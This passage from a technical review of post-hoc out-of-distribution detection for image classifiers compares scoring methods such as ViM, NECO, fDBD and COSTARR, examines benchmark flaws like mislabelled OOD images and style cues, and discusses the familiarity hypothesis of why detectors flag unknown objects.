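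ViM did better than either of its parts alone on every dataset. Compared with other methods, it was weakest on the photographs of species, where ReAct reached 0.915. Those photographs had the smallest average residual of the four datasets, 4.65 against 8.16 for the textures, so the residual added less information.

### Storage and speed

The three scores need very different amounts of storage. The sizes below are for an ImageNet ResNet-50, at four bytes per number.

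| Score | What the detector stores | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 1,000 class means and a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix | 25 MB |
| Nearest neighbours | Features of all 1.2 million training images | 10 GB |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% sample | Features of 12,000 training images | 100 MB |
| ViM, with D = 1,000 | A 2,048 × 1,048 matrix, the vector o and the constant α | 9 MB |

Sun and colleagues found that a 1% sample of the training data, with k reduced to 10, worked about as well as the full set, with an FPR95 of 54.3% compared with 54.7%. They measured 10.3 milliseconds per image when searching the full set and 7.0 when using the largest softmax probability. Zhang and colleagues found a far greater slowdown, so the search software probably has a large effect on speed.

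### Scores built on neural collapse

If training continues after a classifier has learned its training images, the features tend to settle into a simple pattern called neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, describe four parts of it:

- The features of each class cluster tightly around the class mean.
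- The class means are equally far from the overall mean and spread out at equal angles, as widely as possible.
- The last layer's weight vectors line up with the class means.
- The classifier's answer becomes the class with the nearest mean.

With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(K − 1), so the angle approaches 120° for three classes, about 96° for ten, and just over 90° for a thousand.

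Neural collapse could help or harm detection. Tight clusters leave more empty space between them, and *GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) reports that OOD features tend to be more scattered than ID features. But a network that gives all dogs nearly the same features has discarded most of the differences between dogs, and it may give a fox those features too. The paper also notes that collapse is often seen as a limitation because it can lead to confident mistakes.

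NECO, a score that Ammar and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies on the fact that collapsed ID features lie almost entirely in the few directions spanned by the class means. It measures the fraction of a feature vector's length that lies in the main directions of the training features:

S(x) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

Here Ph is the part of h in those directions. If that part has length 4 and the remainder has length 3, the whole vector has length 5 and the score is 0.8. NECO's score is a ratio, so doubling all the features doesn't change it, unlike the remainder length that ViM uses.

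fDBD, which Liu and Qin introduced in 2024, measures how far the features are from the boundaries where the classifier would change its answer. If the predicted label is j, the distance to the boundary with label k is

(z_j − z_k) / ‖w_j − w_k‖

The score averages this over all the other labels, then divides by the distance from h to the mean of all training features. The division stops an input from scoring highly just because its features are far from everything.

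GROOD adds an artificial "unknown" point to the class means and uses softmax to convert an input's distances from all these points into probabilities. It then calculates how the loss would change if the artificial point moved. This gives a vector whose length is the probability of "unknown" and whose direction depends on where the input's features lie relative to that point. GROOD scores the input by comparing this vector with the nearest one from the training images.

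In Müller and Hein's tests on 44 networks, the average FPR95 was 46.0% for NECO and 47.8% for fDBD. Both beat the energy score's 53.0% but did much worse than the normalised Mahalanobis score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found fDBD among the best scores for convolutional networks, which include ResNets, when the shift was large. Other scores did better on a vision transformer.

### Which directions matter

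All these scores need a rule for weighting each direction in feature space. Li and colleagues tested how much a poor rule worsens detection with the Mahalanobis score, using four ImageNet networks. They pooled the ID features with those of one OOD dataset, found the main directions of variation (principal components), and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC on that OOD dataset.

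Keeping only these components raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features. The networks had therefore computed useful features, but irrelevant ones obscured them in the ordinary score. A real detector could not select components this way, because the selection used the OOD images.

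The choice of components also failed to transfer to other kinds of data. On one of the transformers, the 32 components chosen for new object classes improved detection of those classes but significantly worsened detection of textures and photographs of species.

In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. A detector that scores inputs by their closeness to 0 uses the best possible description of the ID data, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A detector that treats lower numbers as more familiar has an AUROC of about 0.92. If the OOD inputs are centred on −2 instead, the first detector still gets 0.86 but the second gets 0.08. The ID data are the same in both cases, so they alone aren't enough to choose between the detectors.

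The same applies to directions in feature space. The training images show how much dogs vary in each direction, but not in which directions foxes or airplanes will differ from dogs. A high-variance direction may reflect only lighting, or it may separate an unknown class from dogs.

Modeling the ID features more accurately can make detection worse. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance of a ResNet-50's features with one that treats all directions alike. At each step, the fit to the ID data worsened but the AUROC for new object classes rose. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found in 2018 that the Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance with a CIFAR-10 network. The best way to weight the feature directions seems to depend on both the network and the OOD inputs.

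ID data can still reveal some directions that are mostly noise. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that keeping only the main components of the training features improved several detectors. The relative Mahalanobis score also uses ID data, to discount departures that have little to do with class. It takes the squared distance to the nearest class and subtracts the squared distance to the mean of all training features, measured with their overall covariance. In Müller and Hein's tests, this lowered the average FPR95 only from 42.5% to 41.8%. In Li and colleagues' tests on new object classes, it improved detection with ResNets but made little difference or worsened it with vision transformers.

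### Whether combining scores helps

Combining a distance score with a confidence score helps if they fail on different inputs. Sun and colleagues applied ReAct's cap on large features before searching for nearest neighbours. On a network trained to pull features of the same class together, this lowered the average FPR95 from 38.5% to 26.5%.

The benefit isn't consistent. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis score and the largest softmax probability on the same scale and added them. The sum beat both scores on textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on photographs of species or new object classes. ViM didn't consistently beat simpler scores either. In Müller and Hein's broader comparison, its average FPR95 was 41.9%, about the same as the ordinary Mahalanobis score's 42.5% and seven percentage points worse than the normalised version's.

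A hybrid score also needs a weight, α, that sets how much each part counts. Wang and colleagues report that α is easy to tune for some kinds of OOD images, but that it is hard to improve results on all of them at once. They recommend weighting the logits and the residual equally, since the OOD inputs are unknown in advance. No weighting can help if the OOD and ID features don't differ at all, because the logits and the residual are both computed from those features.

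## How well post-hoc detectors work on benchmarks

On a standard ImageNet test, the best post-hoc detectors separate known classes from very different images with an AUROC of about 0.96. When the new classes are harder to tell apart from the known ones, the best AUROC for the same network is about 0.78, barely above the 0.76 from using the largest softmax probability as the detection score. These results depend on which images the benchmark counts as OOD and how the classifier was trained.

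### Building a benchmark

A benchmark pairs held-out ID images with OOD images from classes the classifier has no label for. Researchers have chosen very different datasets for these tests. Zhang and colleagues charted the tests in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. Their test suite, OpenOOD, standardizes the datasets, the tuning images and the code.

For ImageNet, OpenOOD uses 45,000 held-out ImageNet images as the ID test set. The near-OOD group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 images. The far-OOD group contains plant photographs from iNaturalist, a texture collection, and varied web photographs called OpenImage-O. OpenOOD computes an AUROC for each dataset and takes the unweighted average within each group, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard despite being about an eighth of the size.

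Zhang and colleagues left out the shrunken scene photographs used in the original ODIN tests because obvious artefacts in them made detection trivial. They also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

### Known classes among the OOD images

ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that photographs containing none of them are hard to find. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets and counted those that showed an ImageNet class.

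| OOD dataset | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the categories themselves overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, the picture contains a known object. The "striped" textures often show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class, so labeling those pictures as out-of-distribution may partly explain the poor results of logit-based scores on them.

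Suppose a share q of the supposed OOD images are really ID, and the detector accepts 95% of them, as it does with other ID images. Then

reported FPR95 = 0.95q + (1 − q) · true FPR95

If a fraction q of the images labelled OOD are actually ID, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1 − q/2, because it could only guess between those images and the correctly labelled ID images. For SSB-hard, where q is 41.6%, its AUROC would be about 0.79 and its reported FPR95 about 40%. SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD group, so these mislabelled images probably account for some of the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results.

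The errors can even favour a weaker classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox, an unknown class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which counted as a mistake, while a ResNet-50 took the animal for a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a success.

To build NINCO, researchers looked through every image in 64 OOD classes and dropped any that were ambiguous. A classifier's five best guesses were on the screen to remind them of the thousand known classes. The researchers picked the OOD classes to be varied and difficult, so they are not a random sample of unknown things.

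### Style as a giveaway

OOD images can also differ from ImageNet in ways unrelated to their classes. Most of NINCO's images come from other sources, with different framing and lighting, and a detector could respond to those differences instead of to the new objects.

Yang and colleagues designed ImageNet-OOD to reduce this problem. Its 31,807 images come from ImageNet-21K, which was collected by the same procedure as ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC over 13 convolutional networks, with OpenImage-O for comparison.

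| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 |

ASH beats the softmax score by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but this lead disappears on ImageNet-OOD. None of the eight newer scores tested there beat the softmax score by as much as one point. The difference in style between the datasets may not fully explain this, because their classes also differ. ImageNet-OOD excludes animals and plants because the labels for living things overlap in ways that are hard to separate.

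Other experiments in the same paper suggest more directly that detectors respond to style. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, but the share of ImageNet-OOD images with lower ViM scores than the photograph fell from 99% to 62%. They also compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in unfamiliar styles. A detector of new classes should give the ImageNet-R pictures higher scores, but the AUROC was 0.48 for the softmax score and 0.36 for ViM. ViM therefore usually gave a lower score to a known class in an unfamiliar style than to an ordinary photograph of an unknown class.

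The detectors were then tested on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar classes, so every AUROC should be close to 0.5. This held for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors gave blurred photographs clearly higher OOD scores than ordinary ImageNet images, and noisy photographs lower ones. Blur and noise can evidently shift the scores even when the network has learned nothing.

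This sensitivity lowers detectors' scores in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, which counts corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes as ID. On ImageNet, the near-OOD AUROC of the largest softmax probability fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other detectors also lost more than 0.10.

### Results on ImageNet

For a normally trained ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues report these AUROCs in the standard test:

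| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 |

The best score improves on the softmax baseline by more than ten points on far-OOD images and by about two on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

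*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) reports more recent results for 15 existing detectors and its own on four ImageNet classifiers, using the same OOD datasets. The table gives the average of the near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs. ResNet-50 and RegNet are convolutional networks, and the other two are transformers. GEN computes a form of entropy from the softmax probabilities, and CADRef compares an input's features with those typical of the predicted class.

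| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Energy | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| SCALE | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| ViM | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| GEN | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| CADRef | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

SCALE scores highest on ResNet-50, but on both transformers it does much worse than the softmax baseline, the oldest method in the field. CADRef has the best average over the four networks, 0.87 against 0.82 for the baseline. A developer who used a ResNet-50 ranking to choose a detector for a transformer could easily end up with one worse than the baseline.

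More accurate classifiers don't necessarily make detection easier. Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers that labelled about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50, but the transformers showed no clear advantage in detection. Zhang's team suspects that most post-hoc scores suit convolutional networks because researchers developed the scores on those networks.

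### The same network with different training

A ResNet and a transformer differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. In January 2026, Krumpl and colleagues isolated it by testing 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes. They used eight OOD datasets: the five from OpenOOD, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and the simple synthetic images published with NINCO.

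Detection improved with classifier accuracy, as many researchers had assumed, but only up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation, was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but −0.08 is so weak that accuracy predicts almost nothing in the upper range. The rise may not apply to ordinary networks, because most of the less accurate networks tested had been trained on images altered to cause mistakes.

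Some training recipes that raise accuracy harm detection. Mixup, for example, trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. This narrows the range of the largest logits, so their values for ID and OOD inputs overlap more. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, mixup raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8% but lowered the average AUROC over six OOD datasets from 0.945 to 0.835 for the energy score and from 0.934 to 0.878 for the largest softmax probability.

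Krumpl and colleagues also measured where the variation in AUROC came from. The kind of OOD data accounted for 34% of it, and the pairing of detector and recipe accounted for another 21%, far more than either the detector or the recipe did alone. When they left out the near-OOD datasets, on which every detector struggles, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

SCALE had the best average rank across the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21. But SCALE, ASH and ReAct all performed at or near their best with the original training recipe, and their results varied widely with the others. These methods depend on patterns of large activations that newer recipes change. fDBD, which measures the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, was steadier, losing an average of 2.2 points relative to the original recipe. GRAM, which checks how features vary together in early and late layers, lost 1.7 points and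 had an average rank of 6.54.

GRAM's strong result is surprising because it was among the weaker methods when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the same kind of network, with AUROCs of 0.617 for near-OOD and 0.797 for far-OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, which is closer to the original method because it includes the earlier layers. They also gave digits, clothing and synthetic images half the weight in the average, and early layers may be good at detecting those. Either difference could explain the change in rank.

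Detectors also differ in which ID images they wrongly flag. The largest softmax probability had an average AUROC of 0.907 with ID images the classifier labelled correctly and 0.677 with those it mislabelled. GRAM's was 0.897 in both cases. False alarms from the softmax score therefore fall mainly on mislabelled images, which is useful under the error-based definition of OOD but a fault under the distribution-based one.

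For classifiers trained with heavy regularisation or unusual recipes, Krumpl and colleagues recommend distance and statistical scores such as nearest neighbours, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis. This is sound advice for avoiding a collapse in detection performance, but these scores can still perform poorly, as nearest neighbours did on ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only 0.593.

### Choosing a score by the type of shift

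Knowing roughly how far the OOD inputs will be from the training data may help a developer choose a score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier examined this in a study first released in November 2025. They trained one convolutional network, VGG-13, from scratch and fine-tuned one vision transformer on four sets of small photographs, with between 10 and 200 classes. They used CLIP, the model trained on images and text, to sort the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups. Then they ranked the detectors in each setting and identified those statistically tied for first place.

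| Task | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified ID images | GEN, largest softmax probability | GEN, largest softmax probability |
| Near shift | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Middle and far shifts | fDBD, CTM, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

NNGuide combines the energy score with the similarity between an input's features and the nearest training features. CTM compares the direction of the input's features with that of each class's typical features. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient, and kernel PCA measures how poorly the main patterns in the training features reconstruct the input's features.

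The study links these results to neural collapse, in which each class's features form a tight cluster around their mean. The VGG-13 features came close to this pattern, so scores based on class means and boundaries worked well for larger shifts. The fine-tuned transformer kept more of the structure from its earlier training, and its class means were less useful for detection.

The agreement on misclassified images is the firmest result because it holds for both networks and matches what Yang and colleagues found on ImageNet. The recommendations for each kind of shift need more caution because they come from only two networks and small images. For three of the four training sets, the middle group also includes the shrunken scene photographs that Zhang and colleagues excluded because of their artefacts. The transformer may also have seen some of the "unknown" classes during its earlier training,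 and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not check exhaustively for this.

Detector rankings on everyday photographs may not carry over to medical images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark that tested 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 medical datasets. Methods that do well on natural images often failed on the medical data, and scores based on features usually beat those based on probabilities. Changes in how the images looked were easier to detect than new classes.

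### Small benchmarks and large ones

Outlier exposure, which uses unrelated images during training as examples of the unknown, shows how misleading results on a small benchmark can be. On CIFAR-10, using the largest softmax probability as the score, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.986 over six OOD datasets, which left almost no room for improvement. Normal training reached 0.934 with the same score.

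In their larger tests the order reversed, and normal training did better than outlier exposure, not only at detecting new classes. When corrupted and restyled ImageNet pictures also counted as shifts to detect, and the maximum logit was the score, normal training averaged 0.827 overall. Outlier exposure averaged 0.789 with photographs of places as the outliers and 0.715 with general web photographs.

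The small tests had already hinted at this. When Wang and colleagues split the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet into known and unknown ones, the AUROC was 0.798 with normal training and 0.787 with outlier exposure. The known and unknown images came from the same collection, so style was less useful for telling them apart.

The maximum logit was among the best scores at both scales. It doesn't rank first in most ImageNet tables, but it needs no tuning, whereas the best settings for ReAct changed from one OOD dataset to another.

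### Deliberately altered inputs

All the tests so far use images that nobody has altered to fool the classifier. Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier give the wrong label, even though the image looks almost the same to a person. A detector may miss such an image because the changes may leave the one quantity the detector measures looking normal.

Gursoy and Mansard tested this with ten standard ways of altering ImageNet pictures. The table gives the average AUROC for separating altered pictures from unaltered ones.

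| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ViM | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| GEN | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| TriScore | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Most single scores perform only slightly better than guessing. ViM, nearest neighbours and CADRef each scored 26 to 28 points lower than on ordinary OOD images.

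TriScore combines three signals from the same classifier. The first is an energy score, adjusted for labels whose logits are usually high. The second estimates the smallest change in the features that would make the top label tie with the closest competing labels. The third measures how much the probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped. For each input, TriScore gives the most weight to the signal that is most unusual compared with ID images.

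The combination had the best average AUROC on all four networks, though on Swin-T it led GEN by only half a point. Its AUROC was about 17 points lower than on ordinary OOD images, a smaller drop than that of the feature-based scores. It was mediocre on ordinary OOD images, averaging 0.83 over the four networks, and seven of the 15 other detectors did better.

Even 0.72 is too low to rely on for security, and these figures come from an easy version of the problem, in which the alterations targeted only the classifier. Gursoy and Mansard report that TriScore is not robust against an attacker who also targets the detector, and that images altered this way often get past several other scores too.

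### Reading a benchmark average

A benchmark average is most useful for ruling out detectors. If a detector does worse than the softmax baseline on the developer's type of network, the developer has little reason to deploy it without strong evidence from their own data. The average is much less useful for choosing among the best detectors, because their ranking changes with the network, the training recipe and the OOD images.

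A detector's AUROC depends on the mix of OOD images, because the AUROC for a mixture is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. On the ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues tested, ViM scores 0.824 and relative Mahalanobis 0.817 if near-OOD and far-OOD images are equally common. If 80% of the OOD images are near-OOD, ViM falls to 0.762 and relative Mahalanobis to 0.789. For a pathology laboratory that expects rare cancers of the same organ, the near-OOD column is the most relevant.

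A detector can also fail almost completely on some classes with little effect on its average. The best detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested on NINCO, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, had an FPR95 of 98% on Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labelled as sea lions, and 84% on doughnuts, which it often labelled as bagels. The average counts 64 classes equally, so reducing the FPR95 on fur seals to zero would lower it by only about 1.5 percentage points. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every OOD class.

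For simple faults, they recommend grading a detector pass or fail instead of averaging its results. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every plain black, white and grey image in their tests. A covered or broken camera can produce such images, so a vehicle maker would want to know about this failure however well the detector does on photographs on average.

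Some published error rates also rely on a threshold that nobody could set in practice. In their benchmark tables, Gursoy and Mansard choose the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD test images, which requires having those images. For actual use, they recommend setting it on held-out ID images, for example so that it flags 5% of them. An engineer can measure this false alarm rate before deployment, but not the share of unknown inputs the detector will catch, because that depends on what those inputs turn out to be.

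## Whether detectors respond to novelty or to missing familiarity

A cat and dog classifier could give an airplane a low detection score for two reasons. The network may respond to the wings, which cats and dogs lack, or it may detect no fur or muzzles. The difference matters when a picture contains something new but nothing familiar is missing, such as a dog in front of an airplane. A detector that only measures missing familiarity will accept that picture.

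In 2022 Dietterich and Guyer proposed that the maximum-logit score works mainly because pictures of unknown objects lack familiar features, not because the network detects new ones. They called this the familiarity hypothesis.

They reason that training gives the last layer features that respond to patterns useful for telling the known classes apart. An unknown object usually contains fewer of these patterns, so the features respond weakly and every logit is lower. This can happen even if no feature responds to anything specific to the new object.

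Dietterich and Guyer found some support for the missing-familiarity explanation by counting active features. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, about ten features exceeded an activation of 1 for a typical picture of a known class, but only about six did for the other four classes. Several studies had also found that unknown objects produce shorter feature vectors, but this isn't a general rule. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, note that other work found longer vectors for unknowns, and that some known classes have shorter vectors than the unknowns and others have longer ones.

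### The blurring experiment

To find out which features lower the logit, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, birds and trains, and held out seven others, including cats, cars and sofas. Their test pictures came with an outline of each object, so they could blur the object and leave the background sharp. If blurring the object changes a feature, that feature must depend at least partly on the object.

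They called a feature a presence feature if blurring lowered its average activation by more than 0.02, and an absence feature if blurring raised it by more than 0.02. The feature's weight for a given label can be positive or negative, which makes four types:

| | Positive weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Presence feature | Positive presence: blurring lowers the logit | Negative presence: blurring raises the logit |
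| Absence feature | Positive absence: blurring raises the logit | Negative absence: blurring lowers the logit |

For the label "dog", a feature that responds to muzzles would be a positive presence feature. A feature that activates when there is no fur and counts against "dog" would be a negative absence feature. Under the hypothesis, these two types should account for most of the drop in the logit when the network is given an unknown object.

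Feature j contributes w_kj · h_j to the logit for label k. Dietterich and Guyer took the average contribution over known pictures of that class and subtracted the contribution in the OOD picture. Adding up these differences shows how much each type of feature lowered the logit. For the OOD picture with the lowest maximum logit, the results were:

| Type of feature | Reduction in the logit |
|---|---|
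| Positive presence | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | 0.130 |

The two predicted types account for about 98% of the total. The figure for negative absence features is slightly ambiguous, because these features might rise in response to either the missing fur or something in the new object. But positive presence features alone account for 83%.

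This was the most extreme picture, but the pattern held for the rest. Across all 857 OOD pictures, positive presence features explained nearly all the variation in the score. These features were more active in the OOD pictures with the highest logits, which a detector would miss, than in a typical picture of the known class. So the misses came from unknown objects that happened to activate familiar features.

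### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer drew three predictions from the hypothesis and tested each one.

The first prediction was that the maximum logit would detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis score. Each logit gives most weight to the features that matter for its own label, whereas the Mahalanobis score weights the features the same way for every class. The table gives the AUROC when the known and unknown classes come from the same collection. DICE is an energy score computed with only the 10% of the last layer's weights that have the largest average contributions.

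| Collection | Maximum logit | DICE | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.757 | 0.738 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette (a small part of ImageNet) | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier unknowns | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder unknowns | 0.732 | 0.733 | 0.515 |

The DICE results also fit the hypothesis. DICE drops every negative weight, so the presence of a new pattern can't lower a logit. DICE still detects unknown classes almost as well as the maximum logit does.

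The poor Mahalanobis results are weaker evidence, because which of the two scores does better depends on the network. When Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks, even the ordinary Mahalanobis score had a lower average FPR95 than the energy score, which usually behaves much like the maximum logit. The order can also depend on the kind of data. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) describes a network that identifies plant diseases from gas sensor readings. The Mahalanobis distance in a five-unit layer detected unknown pathogens with an AUROC of 0.971, the best of all the methods tested and far better than the softmax score.

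Feature length may explain some of the disagreement. If unknown objects mostly produce weak activations, their feature vectors are short, and the ordinary Mahalanobis score often misses such inputs. Dietterich and Guyer didn't test the normalised version, so the ordinary score's poor results may reflect a flaw in that score more than they support the hypothesis.

The second prediction was that hiding a known object would make it look like an unknown one. The AUROC was 0.671 with sharp pictures of both known and unknown classes, and fell to 0.540, close to chance, when Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects. The drop fits the hypothesis, but a blurred patch is also unusual, and in the *ImageNet-OOD* experiments blur changed even untrained networks' scores. A dog partly hidden behind an ordinary fence would be a cleaner test, because the fence hides familiar features without adding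 anything strange.

The third prediction was that training on additional labelled classes would improve detection. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten known and ten unknown classes from CIFAR-100, then trained one network on the ten known classes alone and another on those ten plus the remaining 80. They scored both networks by the largest logit among the ten known labels. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

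Their explanation is that the extra classes made the features more specialised. In the first network, most features were active on 30% to 50% of the known-class pictures, and none was active on less than 20%. In the second, many features were active much less often, and five of the 384 were active on 2% or fewer. A more specialised feature is less likely to respond to an unknown object by chance.

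In the second network, unknown objects still activated fewer features than known ones, and their contributions to the logits were still smaller. This fits missing familiarity better than another possible explanation, that an unknown object lowers the "dog" logit through what it contains. That could happen because the last layer also learns from the 80 extra classes which patterns count against "dog". The size of the gain may not carry over to other settings, since many CIFAR-100 classes are closely related and the extra classes probably included some that resembled the unknowns. The method also requires retraining, so a developer who has only a finished classifier can't use it.

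### A familiar object next to a new one

The hypothesis implies that a detector will miss a new object if a familiar one is in the same picture. Suppose the last layer of the cat and dog classifier uses three features, which respond to fur, muzzles and long straight edges. The weights for "dog" are 1, 2 and 0, and the logit for "cat" is always lower than the logit for "dog".

| Picture | Fur | Muzzle | Straight edges | Logit for "dog" |
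|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Airplane filling the frame | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| Dog in front of an airplane | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2 | 6.5 |

With a threshold of 3, the detector flags the airplane on its own but accepts the dog in front of the airplane. That dog scores higher than the dog on grass. The feature for straight edges responds strongly to the airplane, but its weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the score.

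Dietterich and Guyer didn't test this case, and they removed pictures with several objects from their blurring experiment. But it does occur in real photographs. In a flying fox photograph from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a network confidently recognised the oranges in the background. *Building One-class Detector for Anything* (2023) describes the same problem in pictures such as a dog on a chair, where only one of the two objects belongs to a known class.

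Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. *Building One-class Detector for Anything* does this with Grounded-DINO, a model that draws boxes around objects matching a list of words. The method then subtracts the lowest familiarity score among the boxes from the highest. If a dog scores 0.9 and a chair 0.2, the difference of 0.7 suggests a mixture of known and unknown objects, whereas two dogs scoring 0.9 and 0.8 give only 0.1. This works only if Grounded-DINO draws a box around the new object, which it may not do if nobody thought to name that object, so the word list has to include names for things outside the known classes.

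Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, instead model which objects appear together in the training images. A dog in front of an airplane could then stand out as an unusual combination. They report competitive results on difficult tests, including full-spectrum ones. But a new object can appear in an ordinary scene, and an unusual combination may contain only known objects.

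### Features that the last layer suppresses

In the example above, the features contained evidence of the airplane, but the weight of zero removed it from the logit. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that this happens often in real networks. According to their attenuation hypothesis, training gives each label small weights on the features that matter mainly for other labels. This helps separate the known classes, but it also suppresses activity that could reveal an unknown input. In the networks they examined, every feature had a large weight for at least one label and a weight near zero for others.

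Their detector, COSTARR, therefore uses the features both before and after weighting. If m is the predicted label, it makes a list C of all the features h_j followed by all the products w_mj · h_j. It compares this list with μ_m, the average list for training images that the network correctly labelled m:

S(x) = λ · ½ · (1 + cos(C, μ_m))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and λ is the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

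Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate this with one ImageNet class and Hiera-H, a large vision transformer. They compared 40 images of the class with the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logit was 8.959 for the known images and 8.143 for the unknowns, only 9% lower. The average COSTARR score was 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the unknowns, 43% lower. The unknowns were chosen to be hard cases, but this is a single class, and averages don't show how much the individual scores overlap.

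COSTARR also outperformed the maximum logit on NINCO, the hand-checked collection of unknown classes. It raised the AUROC from 0.729 to 0.816 with a ResNet-50, and from 0.786 to 0.907 with Hiera-H. It isn't clear that the suppressed features are the main reason for the improvement. The next table compares versions of COSTARR on NINCO, using a measure that gives credit for accepting a known image only if the classifier labels it correctly. Higher scores are better.

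| Version | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.706 |
| Similarity of weighted features only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
| Similarity of unweighted features only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| Similarity of both, without the logit | 0.690 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.812 |

On the ResNet-50, the unweighted features are essential. On Hiera-H, the weighted features alone provide nearly all the improvement over the maximum logit, even though the last layer has already suppressed the same features in them as in the logit. This gain must come mostly from comparing the pattern of contributions with the usual pattern for the class instead of only adding them, which can help because two images can reach the same logit through very different features.

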